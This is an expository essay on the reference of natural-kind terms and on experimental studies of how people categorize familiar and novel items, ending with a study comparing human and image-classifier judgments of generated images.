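|---|---|---|
| H2O | Yes | No |
| XYZ | No | Yes |

The first row is Putnam's verdict. Chemists had to discover which row describes Earth, but a speaker can fill in the whole table without knowing any chemistry. This also explains how someone can know that the drinkable liquid in rivers is water without knowing that it is H2O, a possibility noted in *To what do psychiatric diagnoses refer?* Haukioja's *Intuitions, Externalism, and Conceptual Analysis* similarly questions whether externalism prevents people from learning by reflection what fixes the reference of their words.

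Applied to the pups, this means giving a speaker every relevant fact about the animals' genes, ancestry, looks and behavior, and asking for a considered verdict. That verdict would settle the case for the speaker's own concept. It would be a fact about the speaker's dispositions, so this reply might predict an answer, which the other replies cannot do. But Gill and Beth Shapiro both know the genetics and have given different verdicts. Jackson and Chalmers can say that the two have different concepts. The more serious worry is that a single speaker may have no steady verdict. Even if Edwin learned all the facts together, he would still have to weigh flying against being alive, and he might weigh them differently on another day.

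### What people say once they know the facts

Experiments can test whether ordinary speakers apply words according to hidden structure, as Putnam thought, and whether their verdicts are steady, as Jackson and Chalmers's argument requires. Putnam also imagined discovering that cats were robots controlled from Mars, and thought that people should still call them cats. In 1996, Nick Braisby, Bradley Franks and James Hampton tested people's responses to stories of this kind. According to Devitt and Porter, only 58% of answers in one experiment and 76% in another agreed with the Kripke–Putnam view. Some people also contradicted themselves, for instance by agreeing both that Tibby, the creature in one story, was a cat, though not a mammal, and that Tibby was not a cat.

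Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon, in *Ambiguous Reference*, asked people about an animal called the catoblepas. Participants read that old writers had described it as a bull-like beast with scales on its back and a deadly gaze, and that researchers think the reports came from sightings of wildebeests. If the word refers to the animals that people saw, catoblepas exist and are wildebeests, but if it refers to whatever fits the description, there are none. Participants tended to say that catoblepas did not exist, but fewer did so after reading how badly early scientists had misdescribed triceratops. People also agreed more readily that catoblepas are wildebeests than that catoblepas exist. Nichols and colleagues concluded that what such words refer to is determined by their causal history in some conversations and by the description in others.

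Devitt and Porter hoped to rescue the Kripke–Putnam view with a better test. They asked 80 people recruited online to write what textbooks should say about catoblepas, so that the question would not suggest an answer. Thirty people treated catoblepas as real animals, 23 said that there were none, and 27 gave answers that fitted neither view clearly. When the researchers then used true-or-false questions, 89% of one group agreed that catoblepas were real animals that people had falsely described, and 82.5% of another group agreed that catoblepas did not really exist. Both groups rated their confidence at 8.3 or higher out of 10 on average. When 62 others judged both statements, 31 contradicted themselves, 30 of them by agreeing with both. Order also seemed to matter, since 77% agreed that catoblepas did not exist if they judged that statement first, compared with 48% if they judged it second.

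Devitt and Porter blame the tests, including their own. They think contradictions on this scale reveal a lack of competence with an unfamiliar word in a fantastic story. That is a good reason not to base a theory of reference on the results. It is a weaker objection if the question is what people do with cases unlike any they know, since the experiment should then include unfamiliar cases. The wording of the statements is a bigger problem. Some participants explained that the creature "as described" did not exist, although a real animal lay behind the reports. This view is consistent, but participants had no good way to express it using the two statements.

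In *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe recruited 600 people online and analyzed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Some read about a substance or animal that looked just like gold, a tiger or water but had a different inner structure. They could say that it was the real thing, that it was not, or that it was the real thing in one sense but ultimately not in another.

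| Lookalike | In one sense yes, in another no | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tiger | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Water | 54% | 21% | 25% |

Putnam's verdict on Twin Earth is the "no" in the last row, which a quarter of people chose. When the sample differed in looks as well as structure, between 69% and 81% chose a plain "no", so people did not choose the mixed answer simply because it was the longest. They may still have used it to say that the lookalike was a borderline case. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest checking whether people would choose similar words for a man of five feet eleven, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. In a second experiment, people rated the two halves of the mixed answer separately, and average agreement was 4.73 and 4.39 on a scale from 1 to 7, only a little above the midpoint.

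Their last experiment used a case much like the dire wolf. A laboratory edits the genes of salmon to make them grow all year round, and the fish look and taste the same as ordinary salmon. People agreed more strongly that these were salmon when the question came up at a farmers' market than in a science laboratory. This held both for 150 people online and for 193 graduate students, mostly at elite American universities. But the setting accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers online and 6.5% among the students, so most of the disagreement had some other source.

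Other studies disagree about how much structure matters. In *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019), Jussi Haukioja, Mons Nyquist and Jussi Jylkkä report three experiments in which people relied on both appearance and underlying nature. Their judgments were graded in proportion to how closely a new sample resembled familiar ones. This counts against both Putnam's view and the idea that people switch between two clear-cut meanings. Haukioja, Jylkkä and two colleagues then gave 600 people stories about samples that matched a familiar kind in everything but deep structure, and asked three types of question. The results, in *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023), went against the ambiguity view and fitted views on which the underlying essence is the only criterion.

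How the question was asked may explain part of the conflict. In an earlier study by Jylkkä and colleagues, only 17% of people chose an answer like "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no", compared with about half in the experiment by Tobia and colleagues. The earlier study asked whether a past judgment that two substances were the same had been correct, which may have led people to look for a single right answer.

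James Genone and Tania Lombrozo tested whether some people go by where a speaker got a word and others by the description the speaker has in mind. They asked people whether two speakers who used "tyleritis", an invented name for a disease, were thinking of the same disease. When the speakers had the same description in mind and had got the word from the same source, 98% said yes, and when both differed, 2% did. When only the source was the same, 44% said yes, and when only the description was the same, 53% did. If each person went by source alone or description alone, each would give opposite answers to these two mixed cases. Genone and Lombrozo didn't find that pattern, and concluded that most individuals use both kinds of information.

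Occupation and country also make a difference. *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask* (Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues, 2025) reports that chemical composition matters more to Italian chemists than to laypeople when they decide what counts as water. It also describes a survey across ten countries in which Indian and Indonesian participants relied less than Americans on hidden structure when judging a lookalike of water, but more when judging lemons that had come to resemble oranges. Laypeople may never have tied "water" closely to chemistry. Barbara Malt found in 1994 that people estimated tea to be 91% H2O and salt water 83%, though they called only salt water "water".

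Externalists can answer all of these surveys with Martí's warning against testing a theory by people's first reactions. When Martí asks students whether pigs would fly if people called birds "pigs", about 80% raise their hands for yes. After a short explanation, they see that changing the word would not make pigs fly. Jackson and Chalmers also want considered verdicts, and the graduate students in the salmon experiment spent an average of 3.4 minutes on the task. More reflection might well remove some of the contradictions about catoblepas, but it is harder to see how it would settle whether the edited fish are salmon, since the graduate students had no evident misunderstanding to clear up.

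### Several concepts under one word

D'Ambrosio instead concludes from philosophers' persistent disagreement about "manipulation" that no single definition is the correct one. Philosophers have proposed perhaps 20 definitions. They agree about most ordinary cases, in which someone manipulates another person on purpose, but disagree about rarer ones, such as manipulation without any intention. He thinks the conventions of English leave open a "cloud" of closely related concepts, which the context of a conversation narrows but does not always reduce to one. His other example is "see". In his own surveys, each of more than 300 people, English speakers disagreed about whether a person who hallucinates a tiger sees a tiger. He thinks English has room for a concept that includes hallucinations and one that excludes them.

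This differs from the vagueness of "tall", because the candidates differ over whether some feature, such as intention, is necessary, rather than marking different points on a scale. It also seems to differ from the ordinary way a word can have several related senses. Speakers can easily tell apart the two senses of "book", a bound object and the text in it, but few notice that they have more than one concept of manipulation until an odd case forces them to choose. D'Ambrosio considers open texture the closest match. Every dire wolf that lived before the species went extinct was both an "animal of this form" and an "animal of this descent", so biologists had little reason to ask which of the two the name stood for.

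His argument relies heavily on disagreement over definitions, but people could share a single concept of manipulation and describe it badly. Similarly, competent speakers of a language follow much the same rules of grammar, yet often cannot state them and may disagree when they try. Disagreement about particular cases, such as the hallucinated tiger or the edited salmon, is better evidence for a cloud, though a single concept that weighs several features would also produce such disagreement.

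On D'Ambrosio's view, the meaning of "dire wolf" does not settle what the pups are, but each of the concepts that share the name may. If each person has only one of these concepts, people will disagree with one another and stick to their answers. If everyone has all of them, answers will change with the setting and the order of the questions, as many did in the catoblepas experiments. Genone and Lombrozo's disease study also suggests that individuals can have more than one concept, but it used an invented word, and people may have had longer to settle on one concept for words they use every day.

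## Adults judging familiar categories, and judging them again

Since the 1970s, psychologists have asked adults which things belong to everyday categories such as "furniture", and then asked the same people again later, to test how settled their judgments are.

### Are bookends furniture?

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, gave 30 Princeton undergraduates 540 pairs of words, each naming an item and a category, such as "apple" and "fruit". The students judged whether each item belonged to the category, and about a month later they judged all 540 pairs again. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category, from 1 to 10.

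The students agreed with one another about highly typical items, such as a chair as furniture, and about unrelated ones, such as a cucumber as furniture, and they stuck to their answers. On items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often changed their minds. *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* (Verheyen, White and Égré, 2019) reports that, overall, 17% of answers differed from the majority's answer about the same item, and students changed 12% of their answers between the two sessions.

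Those rates include many easy pairs, so they understate how often people disagreed or changed their answers about items in the middle of the typicality scale. In 2006 James Hampton, Danièle Dubois and Wenchi Yeh published a similar experiment with students at the University of Chicago. Overall, 19% of answers went against the majority, and students changed 10% of their answers after three to four weeks, rates much like those in the original experiment. For items of intermediate typicality, about 35% of answers went against the majority, again much as in the original, and students changed about 18% of their answers.

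Even these answers were far from random. People who answered at random, with a 65% chance of one answer and 35% of the other, would repeat themselves about 55% of the time. The Chicago students did so about 82% of the time, like the group in the 60–40 example whose members each leaned toward one answer but sometimes gave the other. Students also rarely described the doubtful items as partly in the category. When Hampton and his colleagues offered 40 other students seven options between "not at all" and "completely", the students chose one of these for only 25% to 30% of the items in the middle of the scale.

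People who list the members of a category from memory also agree with themselves more than with each other. In a study published in 1984, Francis Bellezza had people make such lists twice, a week apart. Each person's two lists matched at a rate of 0.69, while lists by different people matched at 0.44.

### Typical members and doubtful ones

Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalyzed 482 of the original pairs, from 17 categories. For 324 pairs (about two thirds), between 5% and 95% of answers were yes. The lists deliberately included many doubtful items, so this doesn't mean that two thirds of the things people meet are doubtful.

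Hampton used the data to test the prototype theory of concepts. According to this theory, people have a summary of what members of a category are usually like, and they say yes when an item is similar enough to it. If so, the share of yes answers should rise with typicality along an S-shaped curve, and it did. Once Hampton allowed for differences between categories, typicality accounted for 86% of the variation in the share of yes answers. Among the 324 doubtful items alone, the correlation between the predicted and actual shares was still 0.85.

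Thirty-six items fell far from the curve. Fewer people called whales, porpoises and seals fish than the typicality ratings predicted, and more people called tomatoes and olives fruit. Hampton suggests that people give more weight to appearance when they rate typicality and more to an item's underlying nature when they decide whether it belongs. Some other items, such as orange juice, may have got high ratings only because people associate them with the category.

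The curve shows what share of students will call olives fruit, but not which students will. It also gives a good idea of which items individual students will waver on, because the items the students disagreed about were largely the ones on which they changed their answers.

### Whether a purpose steadies the answers

One explanation for the changed answers is that the question lacks a context. Someone furnishing a living room may count a television as furniture, while someone working out how many electrical outlets a house needs may not. If people supply their own context each time, they may supply a different one next month.

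Hampton, Dubois and Yeh tested this by giving some students a purpose. One group of 20 got only the question. A second group imagined a practical purpose, such as listing a department store's stock so that staff could find things, and a third imagined an official one, such as drafting a regulation that would affect vegetable farmers nationwide. Minority answers made up 18.6%, 17.1% and 18.0% of the total in the three groups, and students repeated 90%, 91% and 89% of their answers. The experiment would very probably have detected a difference of five percentage points. In a second experiment, 40 more students first talked through the purpose, and minority answers rose to 21% in the group with the official purpose. The clearest exception was tools in the department store, where students seem to have considered which department would sell the item.

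Context can change which word people use. In a 1973 study, the linguist William Labov showed people drawings of cup-like vessels of different widths and heights. As the vessels got wider, people switched from "cup" to "bowl", and they switched sooner if they imagined the vessel full of mashed potatoes than if they imagined coffee. Different people also switched at different points, and they disagreed most about the least typical vessels.

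Koriat and Sorka (2015), in *The construction of categorization judgments*, wrote stories to push people toward a particular answer. They picked ten questions that had divided an earlier group and gave each of 36 students two stories per question, one meant to preserve the earlier majority's answer and the other to bring out the minority's. Their later chapter, *The Construction of Category Membership Judgments* (2017), includes some examples. Before saying whether dancing is a sport, students read about either a sister who competes abroad in salsa and hates losing, or a grandfather in a nursing home who used to dance and now plays chess.

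The earlier minority's answer made up 32% of answers without a story, 42% after the neutral stories and 64% after the stories that pushed people towards it. The majority switched sides on three of the ten questions: whether dancing is a sport, whether fishing is a sport and whether architecture is a science. But the stories didn't reliably make people agree more. The share of answers that went against the majority in the same condition was 32% with no story, 31% after the neutral stories and 24% after the stories that pushed, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

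The two studies are compatible if the kind of context matters. A story that brings competition to mind makes dancing look more like a sport, but a purpose such as drafting a regulation doesn't favor any item. The lack of context therefore explains little of the inconsistency in the original experiment, in which everyone read the same bare question both times.

### Shifting criteria and shifting thresholds

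A student who calls hiking a sport in March but says it isn't one in April may have become stricter about how much effort a sport takes. Or the student may have judged by effort in March and by competition in April. Verheyen and colleagues call the first change degree vagueness and the second criterial vagueness. Psychologists had usually assumed that different people might use different criteria, but that a single person keeps the same criteria and changes only how strictly they apply them.

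Verheyen and colleagues asked 60 first-year psychology students in Leuven, Belgium, whether particular items belonged to particular categories. The students judged the same 132 pairs of item and category twice, a month apart. Three of the categories were ordinary ones: fish, sports and tools. The other three were ones people make up for a purpose: things to rescue from a burning house, ways of getting from Brussels to London, and weapons for hunting. The students changed 16% of their answers about the ordinary categories and 19% about the others. Only eight items got the same answer from every student both times, all of them clear members, such as trout, tennis, hammers and, for the burning house, people.

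The researchers then fitted a mixture model, which sorts people into groups by their patterns of answers. In this model, the probability that a person says yes to an item is

P(yes) = F(α(β − θ))

Here β is how well the item meets the criterion of the person's group, θ is the person's threshold, and α is how sharply answers change near the threshold. F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 where β equals θ. A higher threshold removes the weakest members first and doesn't change the order of the items. A new criterion does change the order, so a student might drop hiking while adding chess.

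The researchers entered each student's two sessions into the model as if they came from two different people, along with answers from about 250 people in earlier studies. If the model put a student's two sessions in different groups, the researchers counted this as a change of criterion.

| Category | Students who changed an answer | Of these, students who changed group |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | 53 | 9 (17%) |
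| Sports | 59 | 14 (24%) |
| Tools | 60 | 17 (28%) |
| Rescue from a burning house | 54 | 11 (20%) |
| Brussels to London | 59 | 7 (12%) |
| Hunting weapons | 59 | 9 (15%) |

Each of the 60 students had six chances to change group, one per category, and 73% did so at least once. Across all the rows, students changed group in only about one in five of the cases in which they changed an answer. A moved threshold or a lapse is enough to explain the changes in the other four-fifths.

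Verheyen and colleagues think even these figures are probably too high for categories in general, because they chose categories in which earlier studies had found two groups of people. A model that assigns students to one of two groups from about 20 answers will also make some mistakes, although most students who switched fitted one group well in the first session and the other well in the second. The result still counts against the idea that each person has exactly one concept per word, and fits D'Ambrosio's "cloud" of related concepts better. Verheyen and colleagues give the example of "fish", which people can use for a zoological group or for seafood.

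People can disagree about a threshold alone, even when the criterion is obvious. *Are Semantic Representations Stable?* reviews studies in which people differed more over what proportion counts as "most" than over what counts as "more than half". People can also disagree without any vagueness. Verheyen and colleagues point out that a person with a form of red–green color blindness may consistently give a light a different color name from everyone else, without feeling any doubt. Such differences in background cannot explain why a single person's answers change.

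### Answers put together on the spot

Koriat and Sorka think people answer a question such as whether olives are fruit by putting together whatever comes to mind, and they doubt that people have a stored answer. They asked nine people what they would consider in deciding whether an egg is an animal. Some of the reasons were biological, such as that eggs contain DNA or cannot breathe. Others were that strict vegans will not eat eggs and that Jewish dietary law treats them as neither meat nor milk. Different considerations might come to mind if the same person were asked again a week later.

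In the simplest version of their model, everyone draws from the same pool of considerations, each of which favors yes or no. A person draws up to seven and goes with the majority, but stops early if three in a row agree. If 70% of the pool favors yes, and we ignore early stopping, the same person would say yes about 87% of the time and no about one time in eight.

The model also predicts confidence from how much the draws agree. With the same pool, at least six of the seven draws favor yes 33% of the time, but at least six favor no only 0.4% of the time. People who give the less common answer have therefore usually drawn a mixed set of considerations, and should be less confident.

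To test this, Koriat and Sorka had 33 students judge 100 pairs seven times, four times on one day and three more times a week later. In the first round, students' confidence averaged 84.6 out of 100 when they gave the majority's answer and 75.3 when they did not. When a student's answers to an item varied across rounds, confidence averaged 73.9 for the answer the student gave more often and 62.7 for the other. First-round confidence also predicted which answers would last, averaging 86 for answers that students repeated at least three times in the six later rounds and 62 for the rest.

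A researcher who can ask a question only once could therefore use confidence as a sign of how settled a person's answer is, but only a rough one, because students didn't always repeat even the answers they were completely sure of. Confidence is also a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. Most people might confidently call a whale a fish, for example, and be wrong. In Koriat's earlier work with general-knowledge questions, when most people got a question wrong, those who gave the wrong answer tended to be more confident than those who gave the right one.

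The assumption of a single pool is too strong, at least in its simplest version. If everyone drew from the same pool, students would match other students' answers as often as their own earlier ones. They repeated their first answer 89% of the time, but two students can have agreed on at most about 78% of the items, given that the majority on each item averaged 79%. Memory may explain part of the gap, since the first four rounds took place on one day. But the month-long studies show a gap too. Koriat and Sorka say only that people with the same background largely share a pool.

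Consistent differences between people also appear when there is no category to decide on. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), people rated emotional scenarios on 17 scales that might describe how someone sees a situation. Individual raters agreed only modestly with one another. But when the researchers split each rater's scenarios into two random halves, the rater's departures from the average in one half correlated at 0.66 with their departures in the other. Each person gave only one set of ratings, so the results don't show whether these differences would last a month.

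### Counting concepts of a penguin

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to count how many different concepts people have behind the same word. They recruited 1,799 people online, about 90 for each of ten animals and ten American politicians. Someone who got "penguin" saw all 36 pairs of the other nine animals, such as a chicken and a whale, and chose the one in each pair that was more similar to a penguin. Every pair came up twice, and people made the same choice both times in 88% of cases.

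Marti and colleagues report that agreement between people averaged 50% and ranged from 33% to 62% depending on the word. They conclude that two people are as likely to disagree as to agree. But these figures cannot be simple rates of matching answers, because when 90 people choose between two options, at least 49% of pairs match however the group divides. The 33% must come from some other measure, perhaps one that corrects for chance, so the 50% average does not mean that agreement was no better than chance.

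The researchers then used a method called the Chinese restaurant process to sort people into clusters, each of which stood for one concept. The method favors a small number of clusters. Before the answers are considered, each new person is more likely to join a large cluster than a small one, and the 91st person has only a 1 in 91 chance of starting a new one. The method weighs this against how well the clusters predict people's answers. It assumes that two people with the same concept would match 88% of the time, the rate at which individuals matched their own answers when asked again. If people match much less often than that, the method adds a cluster.

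It found between 5 and 13 clusters for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician. To estimate how many more a larger sample would contain, the researchers borrowed a formula that ecologists use for species they have not yet caught:

S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂)

S is the number of clusters in the sample, n is the number of people, and f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of clusters with one and two members. If 90 people form eight clusters, three with one member and one with two, the formula gives about 12.5 clusters. Marti and colleagues used a refined version and concluded that at least 10 to 30 variants exist even for common nouns.

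A second experiment supported the count. 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether a finch is smart. When asked again, they gave the same answer 86% of the time. The method produced 6 to 11 clusters for each animal and 6 to 16 for each politician.

The chance that two people share a concept depends more on the sizes of the clusters than on their number. With eight clusters of equal size, the chance is one in eight, or 12.5%. If one of the eight contained 80% of the people, the chance would be at least 64%. Celeste Kidd, who led the research, told Scientific American that the chance for "penguin" is around 12%. The published article gives a range of about 14% to 70% for animals and 13% to 33% for politicians. Kidd's figure is slightly below the article's range for animals, but in either source "penguin" is near the bottom of that range, so it is a poor guide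 to common nouns in general.

The counts also depend on treating concepts as separate kinds. If people differed only in how much weight they give to swimming when they compare animals, and these weights varied smoothly from person to person, there would be no separate concepts to count. A method that can only sort people into clusters would still find several. The evidence for stable differences between people is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular number of concepts.

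People know little about these differences. For each pair, participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with their choice. Their average guess was about two thirds whether actual agreement was close to 0% or close to 80%, and it was clearly higher only when nearly everyone agreed. Someone who gives a rare answer about a new case may therefore expect most people to share it.

### Whether different ratings mean different extensions

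Two people can disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale and still call exactly the same birds penguins. As Scientific American remarks, nobody confuses penguins with albatrosses. Many of the features people disagreed about in the second experiment, such as whether seals are graceful, don't affect what counts as a seal. Some of the disagreement may also have been over what "graceful" means.

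*Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) distinguishes a concept's intension, the properties characteristic of it, from its extension. It describes agreement between people as low for both, and cites the furniture experiment as evidence about extensions. But in that experiment 83% of answers matched the majority's, even though the lists included many doubtful items. Agreement was low for doubtful items such as bookends, but not for clear ones such as chairs.

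Marti and colleagues collected similarity ratings, which concern intensions. Verheyen and colleagues used yes-or-no answers about membership, so people whom their model put into different groups did tend to include different things in the category. Only membership judgments directly show a difference in extension.

A difference in intension could still matter when a new case turns up. All known penguins are flightless, swim well and descend from other penguins, so people who care most about the swimming and people who care most about the descent have no reason to disagree about them. They might disagree if a laboratory bred a bird from penguins that could fly but not swim. Marti and colleagues did not ask about such a bird, so nobody knows whether their clusters would predict who calls it a penguin.

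### Familiar items and unfamiliar ones

The students had known nearly all the items in these experiments, such as bookends, olives and hiking, for years. Their changed answers show that people can know a thing for years without settling on its category. They don't show that people would be less consistent about unfamiliar things. Everyone might classify a new species of beetle the same way, while a new kind of vehicle might divide people more than bookends do.

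The researchers also deliberately chose many doubtful items. Koriat and Sorka looked for pairs on which people had disagreed or changed their answers, and most of the items that Verheyen and colleagues used were borderline cases. The rates of 16% and 19% therefore apply to lists with many doubtful items. In everyday speech, people mostly apply words to clear cases, such as chairs and trout.

Hampton's curve may not hold for unfamiliar cases either. It works well for familiar items because their appearance, behavior and origin usually go together. In 1989 the psychologist Lance Rips described a bird-like creature that hazardous chemicals had made insect-like. People judged it more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird, so similarity would have predicted the wrong category. Hampton replied that people agreed poorly about these creatures, and that such strange stories may lead people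 to reason differently than they do about everyday things. If he is right about the reasoning, results from everyday things are a weak guide to strange ones.

In his own experiment, published in 1995, Hampton described an animal whose parents were zebras but which had grown up on a special diet and now looked and behaved just like a horse. Only a third of people said that it was really a zebra. Likewise, only a third said that a fruit that grew on an orange tree but looked and tasted like a lemon was really an orange. These cases are more like the dire wolf pups than bookends are, but we can't tell from a single figure of one third whether the same people would say "zebra" again a month later.

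## Adults meeting new categories and new objects

People who disagree about whether bookends are furniture have seen different furniture, so their disagreement may come from their experience rather than from how they generalize. Psychologists can remove this difference in experience by teaching everyone an invented category from the same examples, then testing them on items the examples don't cover.

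### One set of examples, several ways to continue

McDaniel, Cahill and colleagues (2014), in *Individual differences in learning and transfer*, used a task about numbers. Herzog and Goldwater (2025), in *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, repeated it with people recruited online. Participants imagine that they work for NASA and are studying an organism from Mars. The organism absorbs some amount of an element called Zebon, and participants predict how much "Beros" it will give off. After each prediction they see the right answer, which follows a V-shaped function:

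- Beros = 229.2 − 2.197 × Zebon, if Zebon is below 100;
- Beros = −210 + 2.197 × Zebon, if Zebon is above 100.

During 200 training trials, Zebon stays between 80 and 120, near the bottom of the V, so the right answers all lie between about 12 and 51. Participants then see new amounts without feedback. Some fall between amounts they have already seen, and others fall outside the training range, from 50 to 75 and from 125 to 150.

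People who have learned the task give much the same answers inside the training range but different answers outside it. For 140 units of Zebon, the V gives about 98 units of Beros, nearly twice as much as anything in training. Someone who answers with the closest memorized example will say about 51. McDaniel and colleagues call people who continue the V rule learners, and people who stay close to remembered examples exemplar learners. Others continue the V as a wave that turns every 20 units, which gives about 10. The wave fits every training example as well as the V does, so it is a real example of a rule like Kripke's quus.

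In Herzog and Goldwater's sample, 71 people learned the training examples well enough. Of these, 16 continued the V, 12 followed the wave, and 43 did neither.

Herzog and Goldwater also used two sorting tasks that Little and McDaniel had published in 2015. In one, people learn to call a pair of shapes a "blicket" if the two match in form or color, and a "dax" if they don't. In the other, they sort made-up words into animals and plants. Nobody tells them that the animal words all end in "k" and the plant words in "t", and they can get through training by noticing this or memorizing the words. The test then includes ambiguous items, which look almost like a training item but belong to the other category by the rule. *A Special Issue Introduction*, a 2026 overview of cognitive psychology in education, gives "blasimark" and "spaksvot" as training words and "blasimart" as an ambiguous one. The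 last two words in the table are invented examples of other kinds of test item that Herzog and Goldwater used.

| Word | In training? | Someone who goes by the last letter | Someone who goes by resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
| blasimark | Yes | Animal | Animal |
| spaksvot | Yes | Plant | Plant |
| blasimart | No | Plant | Animal |
| blasimarg | No | No answer | Animal |
| trovelk | No | Animal | No clear answer |

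Both learners get every training word right, so no record of their training could tell them apart. They disagree about "blasimart", and each learner's method also leaves a word undecided. The training examples don't rule out "animal" as the answer for "blasimart". The experimenters count "plant" as correct because it follows from the rule they made up.

A fourth task, about foods and allergic reactions, follows what Maes, Vanderoost and colleagues (2017), in *Individual Difference Factors in the Learning and Transfer of Patterning Discriminations*, call the "rule of opposites": if two foods each cause a reaction, eating them together doesn't, and if neither does, the combination does. Participants learn that bananas and avocados each cause a reaction, and later judge the two together for the first time. People who have noticed the rule expect no reaction, while people who go by the separate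 foods expect one.

The last column of the next table gives the chance that two people from Herzog and Goldwater's sample fall into the same group, treating the V and the wave as different groups.

| Task | Followed a rule | Did not | Chance that two people are in the same group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebon and Beros | 28 | 43 | 44% |
| Pairs of shapes | 36 | 46 | 50% |
| Made-up words | 20 | 60 | 62% |
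| Foods | 32 | 54 | 53% |

These chances are low for people who had just learned the same examples, and actual agreement may be even lower. With the made-up words, for instance, people counted as rule learners only if they got at least seven of eight test items right, and everyone else counted as an exemplar learner. The exemplar group therefore includes people who guessed or mixed the two methods, and who may not have agreed with one another. But the researchers designed the test items to separate the two groups, so these figures don't apply to new items in general.

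### Whether the habit stays with the person

If people keep to one way of generalizing, how someone handles one new case should help predict how they handle another. Fadler (2012), in *Individual Differences in Function Learning*, describes an earlier, unpublished version of McDaniel and colleagues' studies, which tested this with invented animals. People learned to sort the animals into two categories, then judged near-copies with one feature changed. In half of the copies, the change put the animal in the other category. Exemplar learners on the numbers task who had also learned the animals well tended to misclassify the copies that changed category, because they went by the training animal that looked most similar. Rule learners did about equally well on both kinds of copy.

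A second study used descriptions of imaginary machines. The features of a "morkel" made sense together, but those of a "krenshaw" did not (for example, one machine rolled on wheels in water). Here too, people's results on the numbers task helped predict how they sorted new machines. McDaniel, Wally and colleagues (2025) report in *Individual Differences in Student Learning* that the tendency carried over even between tasks several weeks apart.

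The effect is modest, though. The strongest correlation among Herzog and Goldwater's four learning tasks was 0.40, between the numbers and the shapes. If each task divided people into equal halves, a person would fall in the same half on both of these tasks about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. There was almost no correlation between the made-up words and the foods (−0.06). Herzog and Goldwater still found a common tendency behind most of the tasks. This tendency was unrelated to working memory, the ability to keep several things in mind at once, although McDaniel and colleagues had found that rule learners had more working memory. When Fadler tried to extend the finding to reading, rule learners answered questions about passages better than exemplar learners in her first experiment but not in her second.

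Many people who ended up as exemplar learners had been looking for a rule. Partway through their study, Herzog and Goldwater began asking participants what they had tried to do. Of the 44 people who answered about the shapes, 39 had looked for a rule, and 17 of those had failed to find one. For the made-up words, 31 of 44 had looked for a rule, and 19 of those had failed. So two people with the same aim could disagree about "blasimart" because one of them happened to look at the last letters. Herzog and Goldwater also say that some people switch strategies when their first one isn't working. They cite *Individual and age differences in block-by-block dynamics of category learning strategies* (Gouravajhala, Wahlheim and McDaniel, 2020), in which learners reported their strategy after each block of training.

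The order of the examples matters too. Herzog and Goldwater describe an earlier experiment by Goldwater and colleagues, in which people could learn categories either from the colors of the items or from how their parts were arranged. Rule learners picked up the arrangement when consecutive examples usually came from the same category, but went by color when the categories usually alternated. Exemplar learners went by color in both cases. Jackman's story about the druids depends on the same kind of effect, and the experiment shows that it can happen to real people, at least with categories they have just learned.

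Said and Fischer question whether tests such as the one with Zebon can identify rule learners. In *Extrapolation accuracy underestimates rule learning* (2021), they had 511 people predict the size of bacteria cultures that shrank faster and faster. Participants also chose which of six graphs best matched the culture they had studied. More than a third of those whose predictions would have classed them as exemplar learners chose the graph with the right shape and steepness. A guess would be right one time in six, but a second experiment indicated that easier guessing didn't explain the difference between the prediction and graph tests. Said and Fischer conclude that people can learn a rule and then fail to apply it, perhaps because applying it takes a lot of mental arithmetic.

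This is a good reason not to infer what people have understood from the numbers they give, though it matters less to someone who only wants to predict those numbers. It also suggests that a person's answer about a new case may depend on how they have to give it. Someone who types a number close to the training examples might still pick a graph that goes far beyond them.

None of this work shows whether people would give the same answer about the same new item a month later. Someone who looks for rules in every task might still notice the last letters in March but not in April. Asking people again wouldn't fully settle this, because they might remember their first answer.

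### Images that divide classifiers

People had no earlier experience of the categories in the tasks with numbers and made-up words, but they do when they meet strange examples of things they know well. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) made 1,008 images of such examples for *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, which compares people with image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories.

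The researchers started with four image classifiers that developers had trained to resist changes too small for people to see, which make ordinary classifiers give the wrong label. Taking the classifiers two at a time, they used an image generator to search for pictures that the two would confidently put in different categories, such as "lion" and "race car". The eight categories were two vehicles, a ship, a plane and four animals. Many of the pictures are hard to describe, but all contain something that looks like an object.

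Sixty people in the United States each judged 168 of the images, so ten people saw each one. They chose between the two labels the classifiers had given and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The majority answer of the other nine people predicted a person's choice between 85.0% and 86.8% of the time, depending on which classifier's images the person was judging. This gives a lower estimate of the human ceiling for those images. Two people agreed 81.3% of the time on average, as they would if people split about 90 to 10 on every image. For Hampton's everyday items of middling typicality, the average split was closer to 65 to 35.

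People had only two labels to choose from, and the labels usually named very different things, so the results don't show that people agree more about these pictures than about bookends. Someone who sees only a yellowish blob with something like a mane will choose "lion" over "race car", and so will someone who takes the picture for a lion. Their matching answers show only that both find the picture more like a lion than like a race car. To find out whether they would call it a lion, the researchers would have had to let people reject both labels.

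The classifiers did much worse. On images made to divide them from another classifier, their labels matched people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The two classifiers always disagree about such an image, so each person's choice matches exactly one of them, and the four scores had to average about 50%. But the design did not force all four to be so close to 50%. In a simulation where people's choices followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier scored between 85.5% and 87.9%. With people's actual choices, no classifier stood out in this way, even on images about which all ten people agreed. When people said they were certain, the majority of the others matched them about 93% of the time, but the classifiers still did no better than chance.

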